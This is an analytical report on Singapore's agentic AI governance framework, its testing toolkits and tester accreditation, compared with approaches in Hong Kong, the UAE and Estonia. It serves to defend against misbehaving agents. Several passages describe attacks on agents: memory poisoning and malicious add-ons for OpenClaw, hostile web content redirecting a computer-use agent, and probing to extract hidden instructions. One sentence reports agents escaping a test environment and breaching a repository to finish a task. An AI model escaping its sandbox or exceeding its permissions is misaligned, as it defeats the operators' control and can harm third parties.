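Several companies may be involved in building and running one agent. IMDA distinguishes the model developer, the platform provider, the tool providers, the application builder, the deployer and the end user. One company can hold several of these roles.

IMDA suggests that the deployer's senior leaders decide what agents may do and that its product teams build, test and monitor them. Security teams should probe them for weaknesses, and employees who use the agents should follow the rules and report faults. Contracts with suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection. The deployer should also ask vendors what their agents can do, how they handle data and whether they log the tools they use. If a vendor can't offer enough control, the deployer should consider another product or a narrower task.

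IMDA says the deployer remains accountable whatever its suppliers do, but it leaves open who pays when a vendor's agent causes a loss. A large vendor may also refuse to negotiate with a small company.

### When a person should approve an action

IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint for human approval:

- **High stakes:** editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that could create liability.
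- **Irreversible actions:** deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour:** choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, for example.
- **Limits set by the user:** asking before any purchase above an amount the user has chosen.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats these categories and treats meaningful human control over increasingly autonomous agents as a central challenge for governance.

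An approval request should be short and make the risk clear, because pages of raw logs are of little use to a reviewer. For a complicated plan, letting the reviewer edit it may be more useful than asking for a yes or no. For a high-risk action, the company can require the reviewer to write a justification. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

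IMDA also suggests ways to catch reviewers who approve everything. A company can track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A very low override rate or very fast responses may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. The company can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

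These signs are ambiguous. An override rate of 1 per cent could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is almost always right, and a company can't tell which unless it knows how often the agent is wrong. It could test the reviewer by planting some bad proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches, but IMDA doesn't suggest this.

Reviewers need to understand the work, too. IMDA gives the example of people who use an agent to write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge the code. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, so a reviewer who reads only that reasoning could approve a bad action.

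### Tencent's approval settings

Tencent's CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use, shows how a company can avoid asking for approval too often. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit files, but that approval lasts for the session. Approval to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) is permanent for the project or command. Network requests also need approval, and users set rules that allow external tools, deny them or require CodeBuddy to ask first.

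Permission to run a command oddly lasts longer than permission to edit a file, even though a command can delete a whole folder. Tencent partly makes up for this with monitoring. If a developer has approved a command that fetches a web page, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for approval again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language.

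Users or their organisations can loosen the settings for low-risk projects, which means fewer interruptions. But where individual users choose the settings, those who find the requests most annoying can reduce them.

### Limits in the system and limits in the prompt

A company can tell an agent in its prompt not to delete files, or it can withhold the ability to delete them. IMDA prefers the second approach, especially for riskier actions. A model may misinterpret an instruction or follow a malicious one planted in its input, but it can't use a tool the system blocks. A company can also set system limits once for everyone, while prompts tend to vary from user to user.

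Fixed rules don't suit every risk. For example, harmful content takes so many forms that a second AI model may detect it better than a list of banned words. IMDA also recommends controls that operate while the agent runs, such as a cap on how often it can use a tool. Where a limit is less reliable, the company should add monitoring or human review.

Some of IMDA's sample controls are prompts. For planning errors, it suggests asking the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, or to summarise its understanding before it starts. These prompts are easy to add and may well help, but by IMDA's own reasoning a company shouldn't rely on them alone.

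### The OpenClaw case

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025, shows how much work these limits can take. People instruct it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can handle email, files and code. By default, it has all the permissions of the account that installed it. In a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone present.

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published six days before version 1.5, reports that a vulnerability database listed more than 400 flaws in OpenClaw by late April, more than ten of them critical. Security researchers also found more than 800 malicious add-ons in its public marketplace by mid-February. An attacker can also plant instructions in the agent's long-term memory at different times that look harmless separately but later combine into a harmful one.

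IMDA advises companies to keep the open-source version away from critical systems and from work devices that hold sensitive data. It recommends using several narrow agents instead of one powerful agent, and using controls outside the prompt to enforce approval for payments and deletions, because prompts may be bypassed or "forgotten". It also says the off switch must be somewhere the agent can't reach. To protect passwords, the agent can send a placeholder that another service replaces with the real credential. IMDA also advises companies to test the agent before launch by asking it to do forbidden things and checking that it fails to do them.

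A company that follows this advice will have a safer but less helpful assistant, as IMDA acknowledges. People like OpenClaw because it can access nearly everything they use.

### Rollout, monitoring and change

Under the framework, a company should introduce an agent gradually after testing it. It can start with experienced users, a short list of approved tools or low-risk systems. GovTech did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use the agents, and they could not connect them to external tool servers or use them on critical infrastructure. GovTech later began extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

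Agents produce more logs than people can read, so IMDA tells companies to prioritise monitoring risky activities, such as payments and database changes, and to decide in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may stop the agent until somebody has reviewed the problem. Companies should also make sure that nobody can delete the record of a failure.

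A small change can also have large effects when several agents depend on each other. A new model, a new tool, a different business use, worse performance or a change in regulation should each trigger a review. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. That is reasonable if the system enforces the important limits outside the prompt. But if those limits are in the prompt, rewording it could remove a safeguard, so the change should get a full review.

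### What users need to know

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with a company's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their work. The company should tell customers, when they use the agent, that it is an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. The company may also ask customers to double-check what the agent tells them, although those with no other source of information may be unable to.

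Employees need training as well. They should know how to instruct an agent, when not to use one (with confidential data, for instance) and how agents commonly fail, such as by getting stuck in a loop after an error. They also need a way to report mistakes so that the company can fix the process.

IMDA also worries that companies will lose skills. New staff often learn through simple tasks, and if agents take those over, a company may eventually have nobody who can do the work by hand when the agents fail. IMDA advises companies to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough practice to keep them.

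### What changed between versions

Version 1.0 already had the same four tasks, the four kinds of approval checkpoint and the advice to introduce agents gradually. Version 1.5 mostly adds ways to carry out advice that version 1.0 left vague.

| Subject | Version 1.0, January 2026 | Version 1.5, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Eight | Ten, with third-party agents and system complexity added |
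| Agent identity | Unique and linked to whoever is accountable | Also cryptographically verifiable and centrally tracked |
| Permissions | No greater than the user's own | Also narrow, temporary and generally non-transferable |
| Checking reviewers | Audit them regularly | Track override rates, response times and outliers |
| Failed approval system | No advice | Refuse the action by default |
| Limits on agents | No stated preference between prompts and system controls | Prefer system controls |
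| Changes after launch | Keep testing | Also define what triggers a review and how thorough it should be |
| Case studies | None | Fifteen, including OpenClaw |

The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that the update gives clearer practical guidance, particularly on systems with several agents. IMDA's framework now covers risks specific to those systems, including agents that work towards conflicting goals. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue.

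*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) counts the 5 June edits as a separate update, but they are harder to identify because IMDA's list of changes compares the document with version 1.0 and doesn't mark them. A company that adopted the framework in May would have to compare the May and June texts itself.

### Does the framework define agentic AI?

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares how eleven laws, policies and other documents define agentic AI and concludes that Singapore's framework doesn't define it explicitly. The paper is dated 31 March 2026, two months after version 1.0 appeared, but its footnotes cite the 2020 second edition of Singapore's general AI framework, which predates the current generation of agents.

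In its January 2026 framework, IMDA defined agentic AI systems as ones that "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents". Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, accept this as a working definition but note that it doesn't give a generally accepted account of what an agent is. IMDA has since reworded it to describe software systems made up of one or more agents. The definition now depends even more on the word "agent", which IMDA still explains through common features. The definition is loose, but a company can use it to tell whether the guidance applies to its software.

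Osmond and Jego also object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and this criticism does apply to the 2026 framework. They argue that a model becomes an agent through a change in structure, when software runs it in a loop, turns its output into actions and feeds back the results. In their view, reducing supervision of a chatbot does not make it an agent.

Osmond and Jego are right about what separates an agent from a chatbot. But two agents can run in the same kind of loop while one needs approval for every payment and the other needs none, and a deployer has good reason to treat them differently. IMDA also considers an agent's tools and permissions separately from its autonomy. The 2026 framework covers at length the permissions, sandboxing and surrounding code that Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine.

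Their complaint about human vocabulary is also partly justified. IMDA calls the model the agent's "brain", although it also warns that a model's written reasoning isn't like human reasoning.

### What the framework leaves open

IMDA sets no numerical thresholds. It doesn't say what override rate signals a problem, how large a payment needs approval or how long a gradual rollout should last. One retailer could require approval for refunds above $20 and another only for those above $5,000, and both could say they follow the framework.

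There is good reason not to set numerical thresholds for every company, since a number that suits an IT helpdesk would probably be wrong for a hospital, and any number might soon be out of date. But IMDA could have asked companies to set their own thresholds, write down the reasons and show them to someone outside the company. Without that, customers have little way to tell whether a company deploys agents carefully.

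The framework also doesn't require any disclosure. IMDA recommends telling users about an agent, but a company doesn't have to publish its risk assessment, register its agents or report incidents to the government. There is no penalty for ignoring the advice.

After all the controls are in place, IMDA leaves the company to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This works best when the company would bear the loss. In the Australian gym case, the person who lost a place on the waitlist had no part in deploying the agent, and the framework would not have given them a say.

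## How do the testing toolkits check an AI agent?

A company that follows the Agentic Framework has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so it needs to know how often its agent goes wrong. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation publish several tools to help it find out. The oldest mainly checks the organisation behind an AI system, the next checks the text a chatbot produces, and the newest checks what an agent does.

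### AI Verify

AI Verify (2022) combines a checklist with software. The checklist covers an organisation's processes and follows 11 principles of AI governance. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives two examples of what it recommends: regular tests for safety and possible harms, and tests for potential biases. The software tests the model itself. IMDA designed it for conventional models, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. The software then generates a report that the company can share with stakeholders, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI testing and governance framework*.

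A completed checklist gives little information about any particular agent. A retailer could truthfully record that it tests its refund agent every month, even if the agent fails every test. But for checking agents, a checklist has the advantage of going out of date more slowly than a test result.

### The language-model kit and Project Moonshot

The January 2026 starter kit is a manual for testing applications built on large language models, such as customer-service chatbots. A company identifies the relevant risks, sets its own thresholds, runs the tests, and assesses whether the application is ready to launch. The draft covered four risks, and IMDA added a fifth, bias in decisions, to the final version.

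| Risk | What testers check in the output | Parts they may examine next |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Accuracy within the application's subject, and sensible responses outside it | The system that retrieves documents |
| Bias in decisions | Different results for different groups, or a different decision when one attribute changes | The model, its standing instructions and input filters |
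| Undesirable content | What kind appears, how often, and how easily a user can elicit it | Filters and standing instructions |
| Data leakage | What kind of data leaks, how often, and how easily a user can elicit it | Filters and standing instructions |
| Adversarial prompts | Resistance to attacks from the user or hidden in material the application reads | Filters and standing instructions |

A tester might check a tool that screens job applicants for bias by comparing the success rates of men and women, or by submitting the same CV twice with only the name changed. When testing for undesirable content and data leakage, testers also check whether the application is too cautious, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score.

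IMDA is gradually adding the kit's tests to Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source software for running such tests. In January, two of the kit's ten recommended benchmarks were available in Moonshot and six were still in development. Those six included all five that IMDA was building itself, which cover facts, law and harmful content in Singapore and Southeast Asia. IMDA suggested using two existing datasets in the meantime to test for harmful content in Singapore.

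The kit recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend too much on the application. A leak test has to start from the data that a particular system can access, so a company with a sensitive database must design its own test.

All five risks also apply to agents, but IMDA wrote the January kit for applications that generate text and left agents to future work. A tester who reads only an agent's replies could miss a payment it made during the task.

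### Why the path matters

Testers using the language-model kit first treat the application as a black box and judge its output, then examine its components mainly when the output is poor. The Agent Testing Kit, published in October, extends the examination to every task, including successful ones. Chee reports that testers use it to check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. They also look for unauthorised actions and check that the safeguards work.

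The refund agent from the last section shows why the outcome isn't enough. Suppose a customer is owed $15:

| What the agent does | Outcome | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the order and refunds $15 | Right | Right |
| Refunds $15 without checking the order | Right | Wrong, since it would also have paid someone who was owed nothing |
| Opens other customers' records, then refunds $15 | Right | Wrong, since it saw data it didn't need |
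| Checks the order, finds the payment system down and passes the case to staff | No refund yet | Right |

A test of outcomes alone would pass the first three runs and fail the fourth, so it would misjudge every run except the first.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, had a problem of this kind with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. IMDA reports that the agent tended to answer inaccurately when its source material included expired versions of a document. If the old and new versions agreed on a question, the agent could answer correctly from the expired one, and a tester could discover this only by checking which document it had opened. Cyber Sierra responded by organising the documents so that the agent received only current ones.

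Looking at the path an agent takes also makes failures easier to explain. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adapts ordinary software testing to the components inside an agent and the interactions between them. In its case studies, this approach let developers automate tests and find the causes of failures faster. The case studies don't show that agents tested this way cause less harm once in use.

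IMDA suggests checking whether an agent calls the right tools in the right order, but an agent with more autonomy may find several acceptable sequences, and a test that accepts only one will fail good runs. It would be better to specify the steps an agent must never skip and the actions it must never take, and leave the rest open. Overly strict tests are less of a problem for agents with little autonomy, which may be the most common kind. In AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI systems in the real world*, IBM's Anup Kumar says most of the company's clients in the region are keen on multi-step workflows but limit autonomy.

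### The four steps

According to AsiaOne, the Agent Testing Kit has four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The kit builds on the Agentic Framework, whose testing advice gives a good idea of what each step involves.

**Identify risks.** IMDA suggests four things to test for in an agent. For the retailer, they might become these questions:

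- **Task execution:** Does the right customer get the right amount?
- **Policy compliance:** Does the agent ask for approval before it pays a different account?
- **Tool use:** Does it look up the correct order before it pays, using only the permissions it needs?
- **Robustness:** What does it do if the order database stops responding halfway through?

The retailer should test the agent in a setting as close to the real one as possible. It could copy its order system, fill the copy with invented customers and connect a payment tool that moves no money. The test messages should vary in length, language and tone. If another agent screens refunds for fraud, the retailer should test each agent separately and then both together, because the agents may interfere with each other, or one may pass the effects of an attack to the other.

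Realistic tests are riskier, because an agent with working tools can do real damage. IMDA tells companies to weigh realism against this risk. Chee recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task. A retailer is unlikely to face a breach like that, but its test agent could easily send real money if it still has the live payment password.

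**Analyse results and logs.** A simple program can check whether the agent paid more than the purchase price, but it can't easily judge whether a refusal was polite or whether the agent understood a complaint. IMDA therefore suggests using fixed checks for structured actions and having either people or another language model judge free text. Somebody should also look at each run as a whole, because a pattern may emerge only over several steps.

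A company can assess thousands of runs by using one model to judge another, but the judging model also makes mistakes. The retailer could have staff grade a few hundred of the same runs and see how often they agree with the model. If the model misses failures that staff catch, a high pass rate is weak evidence that the agent works well.

When the retailer changes the model or adds a tool, it should repeat the old tests and compare the results. It should also monitor live use and turn any failures into new tests. This matters particularly when several agents work together. IMDA warns that some of their failures may appear only over time and under realistic conditions.

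### Looking for leaks at City Developments

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, uses an internal system of agents to answer questions about its business. Staff have different access rights, and the company worried most that the system would show them information they weren't allowed to see.

Knovel Engineering, a local AI consultancy, tested this with seven user accounts and four domains (property, financial, commercial and hospitality), which gives 28 combinations. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might end up asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue.

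Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. The comparison matters because a language model can invent a plausible revenue figure. The system has probably leaked the figure if the restricted user's answer matches the authorised one, but if they differ, it may have made the figure up, which is a separate fault that needs a different fix. Knovel also tested whether the system would reveal its hidden instructions in trying to be helpful.

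IMDA presents the case to illustrate a testing method and gives no leak rate, so readers can learn how to look for leaks but not how well CDL's system resisted them. The method's strengths are that it uses the company's own access rules, which no public benchmark could cover, and tests whole conversations, in which a user can gradually approach a forbidden subject.

A leak in such a test would also help CDL find the cause. If the database checks each user's rights before it releases anything, the agent has no forbidden data to reveal. A leaked figure would therefore suggest that somebody had set the permissions wrongly, or that CDL was relying on the model to withhold data.

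### Computer-use agents in the public sector

Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. They chose three tasks: checking the quality of government digital services, testing the safety of other companies' chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

In the social assistance task, the testers gave the agent personal details that an application didn't need and checked whether it left them out. It included them in what IMDA calls "a significant number of cases". The agent's recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the extra details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to use everything it had. The testers could then write more specific instructions to keep unneeded details out.

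An application full of unnecessary details might still succeed, so testing only the outcome could have missed the problem. The log records exactly what the agent typed into the form, but the agent's written reasoning may not be the true cause of what it typed, as IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework.

In the chatbot task, the agent had to send difficult prompts to a chatbot and report the replies. It handled different formats and languages well, but it read the screen through screenshots and had trouble copying longer responses accurately. That is a serious fault in a testing tool, because the results could omit a harmful reply or alter a harmless one.

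The testers also found that hostile material on a website or in a chatbot's reply could sometimes redirect the agent. IMDA suggests restricting which sites the agent may visit and improving its instructions. By the framework's reasoning, the restriction is more dependable.

IMDA's summary uses "some instances" and "a significant number" where a buyer would want a rate. Google also develops agents, so it had an interest in the test results. Even so, the exercise found faults both in ordinary use and under attack, and the framework discloses them.

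### How many runs are enough?

Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, IMDA advises companies to run tests several times. It doesn't say how many, but a simple calculation shows that the number needed can be large.

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run of a task. The chance that it completes *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the agent fails 1 per cent of the time, 20 runs give an 18 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and 100 runs give 63 per cent. The tester needs 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

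| Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures expected in 10,000 live tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

A retailer that sees no failures in 20 runs could therefore launch an agent that makes 100 bad refunds in its first 10,000. Even 299 runs without a failure would only make a failure rate of 1 per cent or more unlikely.

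The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the probability of failure is the same each time. Real tests often don't meet these assumptions. If 1 per cent of customers' messages always confuse the agent and the rest never do, a tester who picks one message at random and repeats it 299 times has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the fault. Picking 299 messages at random raises that chance to about 95 per cent, which is a good reason to follow IMDA's advice to vary the data as well as repeat the runs. Runs are also not independent if the agent has a memory, since what it learns in one run can affect the next, so testers may need to reset it.

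The tester also has to notice the failure. If the model that grades the runs catches only 80 per cent of failures, the number of runs needed to detect a 1 per cent failure rate rises from 299 to 373.

A low failure rate is much less reassuring for security than for ordinary mistakes, because attackers choose their messages deliberately. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and nothing stops the attacker from trying again, 299 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

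Rare and very costly failures are the hardest to find by testing. If a single wrong payment could ruin the retailer, the retailer would be unwise to rely on 2,995 clean runs. A cap in the payment system would be cheaper and more certain, and the retailer would need far fewer tests to check that it works.

### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

Knovel tested CDL's system through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA run. The Sandbox brings together companies with AI applications and specialists who can test them. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), the Sandbox covers both generative and agentic applications in real use, and testers follow the AI Verify framework and the language-model kit. Testers had tested 30 applications through the Sandbox by May 2026, The Edge Singapore reported.

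The Sandbox grew out of a pilot with over 30 companies. The AI Verify Foundation reported in May 2025 that participants asked for shared good practice, standards for what to test and how, accreditation of testers, and more automation. Singapore has since acted on each request to some extent, with two starter kits, a proposed international standard, an accreditation programme and additions to Moonshot. The Agent Testing Kit also draws on work in the Sandbox.

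The results are weaker evidence of how safe AI applications are in general. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* (2025) requires applications entering the sandbox to add something new to what the foundation and IMDA already know. In July 2025 that might have meant an agent, an unfamiliar risk or an industry that the pilot hadn't covered. This is a sensible way to learn about testing, but the 30 applications aren't a representative sample. They also come from companies willing to let an outsider look for faults.

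The overview requires a testing partner to be able to distinguish a test of the application from a test of the underlying model. This is especially important for agents, because even a developer that has tested its model thoroughly can't know which tools and permissions a deployer will add.

### Accrediting the testers

A company that wants an outside test has to find a competent tester. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, about a year after the pilot's participants asked for something similar. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), on the Singapore Economic Development Board's website, describes the programme as reportedly the first in Asia.

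The AI Verify Foundation assesses applicants on five points:

- **Testing service:** whether the firm can competently carry out the specific tests it claims to offer.
- **Good standing:** whether it has a relevant track record and commits to doing business in Singapore.
- **Finances:** whether it is likely to stay solvent.
- **Operations:** whether it has the staff and systems to do the work.
- **Business scope:** whether its abilities match what it advertises.

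Only the first of these is directly about testing AI. The others protect customers from firms that collapse halfway through a job or overpromise, except for the commitment to do business in Singapore, which is presumably meant to build a local industry. That commitment could also deter foreign specialists with no plans to work there, which would limit the programme's use as a model for other countries.

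Seven firms had expressed interest by May, and five of them received accreditation in October. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, may have applied later or not at all, so their absence from the first group doesn't mean they failed.

Accreditation alone doesn't show that a firm can test agents. IMDA released the Agent Testing Kit the same day it announced the first five firms, which left no time to assess them against the published version. Some of the firms do have experience with agents, as Knovel's work for CDL shows, but a buyer should ask each firm what agents it has tested.

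The one-year term seems reasonable, since a firm's skill at designing tests probably changes more slowly than the agents it tests.

None of the five criteria covers who pays the tester. The company whose system is being tested usually does, so a tester known for harsh reports may get fewer clients. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, and accrediting testers for competence doesn't remove it.

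### What does a pass mean?

IMDA says no single baseline could apply to every application, so each organisation sets its own threshold, and passing means meeting that threshold.

An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from the word "pass". Suppose one retailer requires its refund agent to handle 95 per cent of test cases correctly, and the agent scores 96. Another requires 99 per cent, and its agent scores 98. The first agent passes and the second fails, although the second has half the error rate. Even the scores are comparable only if the tests were equally difficult.

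A company could also choose its threshold after seeing the results. To prevent this, the language-model kit puts thresholds in its first step, before any testing, but a customer cannot check whether the company followed that sequence.

A customer would learn much more from a report that included the number of runs, the failures and how serious they were, along with the threshold and when the company set it. The report should also list the model, tools and permissions, because the result applies only to that configuration. A hospital and a shop could then reasonably reach different conclusions from the same report.

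Common tests would help even without a common pass mark. Car buyers, for example, can compare fuel consumption because manufacturers measure it in the same way. EnterpriseSG expects Singapore's proposed international standard on benchmarking and red teaming to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The standard won't by itself settle how to score the steps an agent takes.

A common pass mark may be possible for narrow requirements. For example, no refund agent should refund more than the purchase price without approval, whichever shop uses it. A group of banks or retailers could agree on a list of such rules and the number of runs needed to test each one.

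It would be hard to decide who should set the pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation is an obvious candidate, but IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* lists Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce among the seven premier members that set AI Verify's strategic direction. These four companies know a great deal about testing, but they also sell AI products and would prefer a pass mark that their own agents can reach.

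## What are other small governments doing about AI agents?

Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Estonia and New Zealand all took steps specific to AI agents in 2026. None has an economy much larger than Singapore's, so they too would struggle to make a global firm change its products. Hong Kong and New Zealand advise organisations, as Singapore does. The UAE has ordered its ministries to use agents, and Estonia wants a law that lets people register their agents.

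### Hong Kong: advice backed by a privacy law

The closest counterpart to the Agentic Framework is *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*, from Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD, 2026). It makes nine recommendations to organisations, five of which also apply to individuals who use an agent to process personal data.

Much of the advice resembles Singapore's. An organisation should give an agent only the access rights it needs, log what it does, test it before use, and keep a person in control of decisions that seriously affect people. Other recommendations come from privacy law. An organisation should tell people that an agent processes their data, limit how long the agent's memory keeps that data, and choose a system that lets people see and correct their data. A checklist adds 31 practical steps, from choosing an agent to cleaning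 up after uninstalling it.

Hong Kong's guidance is advisory, but eight of its nine recommendations cite principles in the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, which is binding. The law firm Linklaters, in *Agentic AI and data privacy* (2026), tells clients that the guidance indicates what the regulator regards as compliant. A company that ignores the guidance may therefore be breaking the privacy law, unlike one that only goes against the advice in Singapore's framework.

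PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), published the same day as the guidance, also announces warning letters to three domestic workers who had given lenders their employers' personal details. The employers had supplied those details for employment, so using them for a loan application was a new purpose that needed consent. The same principle applies to agents, so a retailer would probably be in breach if its refund agent passed addresses from customers' orders to a lender.

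However, Hong Kong's guidance covers fewer kinds of harm than Singapore's because it focuses on personal data. An agent that deletes a company's code or pays a supplier twice may not misuse any.

Hong Kong's regulator, PCPD, recommends chain of thought, which means prompting a model to work through a problem in steps, to improve accuracy. It also wants logs to record the reasons for an agent's decisions. Working in steps can reduce mistakes, but the reasons a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its decision. A record of the tools and data the agent used, which PCPD also recommends, is better evidence.

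### Whose text did Hong Kong use?

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, published its guidance seven months after Singapore's framework became available. But the only text on agents from outside Hong Kong that the PCPD names as a reference is a set of security guidelines released about a month earlier by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The PCPD took its definition of agentic AI from those guidelines and based its checklist on them. It says it also consulted guidance from other jurisdictions, but it doesn't say which.

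Singapore may have been one of Hong Kong's sources. Hong Kong's PCPD advises human control over "high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions", which are three of the four approval checkpoints from Singapore's IMDA, in the same order. The sentence before that advice also mentions automation bias. This overlap suggests borrowing, but Hong Kong could have found the categories in another text that had already borrowed them.

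Hong Kong sometimes acted before Singapore. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Hong Kong* (2026), Hong Kong's privacy commissioner warned about OpenClaw and similar agents on 16 March, about two months before Singapore's IMDA published advice on OpenClaw.

Digital Watch's *Hong Kong checks AI privacy compliance across sectors* (2026) reports that the regulator also examined 60 organisations, including banks, government departments and medical services, and found no violations. Those checks began in January and covered AI in general, so they can't show whether organisations follow the August guidance on agents.

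Hong Kong's financial regulators are also running a pilot. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* announces 36 projects, chosen from nearly 100 proposals and involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. The projects will test agents in work such as payments, insurance claims and taking on new customers, and some will use one AI system to oversee another. Technical trials were due to begin in late 2026.

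Hong Kong's financial regulators favoured innovative and technically complex proposals, so the trial results won't represent ordinary use. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox has the same weakness. But the Hong Kong regulators also supervise the firms taking part, so if a trial exposes a serious fault, they can introduce a requirement to address it. IMDA can't do this for most of the companies in its sandbox.

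### The United Arab Emirates: a target for ministries

The UAE is trying to lead by using agents. In April 2026, its Cabinet announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt it.

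In May, the UAE Cabinet approved a federal framework that requires each ministry to form a team under its minister, set targets and choose indicators of progress (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). The government also plans to train 80,000 employees. By late November, it had enlisted nine technology companies to help (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

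The UAE's plan is an order to deploy agents, although the government calls it a "framework", whereas Singapore's framework is advice on whether and how to deploy them. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes the 50 per cent target as a mandate. The mandate binds ministries but not private companies.

The nearest thing to Singapore's guidance is a manual for designing government services, which the National Committee for Agentic AI launched in August for federal ministries and agencies. Al Bayan's *الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes how an assistant should handle a request:

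- It works out what the person wants and explains the steps.
- It uses information the government already holds, so that nobody has to submit the same document twice.
- It gets the person's consent before taking any action.
- If something goes wrong, it passes the case to a member of staff along with a full record, so that the person doesn't have to start again.
- At the end it gives a clear result, which the person can question, correct or object to.

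The right to object is a strength of the UAE manual. Singapore's framework tells companies to give customers a contact in case something goes wrong, but the UAE manual makes objecting part of the service. The person who lost a place on the waitlist in the Australian gym case would have needed a similar right, although the UAE manual offers it only to the person using the service.

Asking for consent before every action may work less well, because someone renewing a licence could face a string of requests and start approving them without reading them. IMDA avoids some of this by reserving approval for risky or unusual steps.

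Mohammed bin Taliah, who is in charge of services in the UAE project, told the committee's workshop for ministries and federal bodies that the government will judge the assistant by whether it completes the service, not by how many messages it exchanges, according to Al Bayan. That makes sense for somebody who just wants a licence, but a tester who looked only at completed services would miss an assistant that opened the wrong person's file along the way.

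The incentives are more worrying, because an official who reports that an agent isn't ready may hurt the minister's performance score. The Cabinet plans to introduce agents in phases and assess them as it goes, which should help if the assessors are free to stop a project. Each ministry's team also chooses its own indicators, so two ministries could both report reaching 50 per cent after automating very different amounts of work.

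Dubai Media Office reported from a government retreat in May that Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, called the project "a model that will inspire the world". Other governments are unlikely to adopt the manual because it is available only in Arabic and is written for civil servants, though Arabic-speaking governments might use it. Foreign officials would probably learn more from the results. If half of the UAE's services run on agents by 2028, its government will know a great deal about how often the agents fail, and its influence will depend on whether it publishes that information.

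### Estonia: identity codes for agents

Estonia began with the narrower problem of how an online service can tell whom an agent represents and what it may do. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the codes would let AI act for a person, company or organisation within defined limits that others can verify and audit.

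Users could set those limits quite precisely. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) gives examples: one agent may only view data, another may prepare a document or draw up a payment, and a third may act up to a certain sum. A shop owner could let an agent prepare a tax return but keep the right to submit it.

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that Estonia's plan extends its existing system of digital identity and delegated authority to agents without making them legal persons. He rejects the suggestion in some press coverage that Estonia was about to give legal rights to machines. He was giving his personal view, but it fits the government's description of agents that act on behalf of somebody else.

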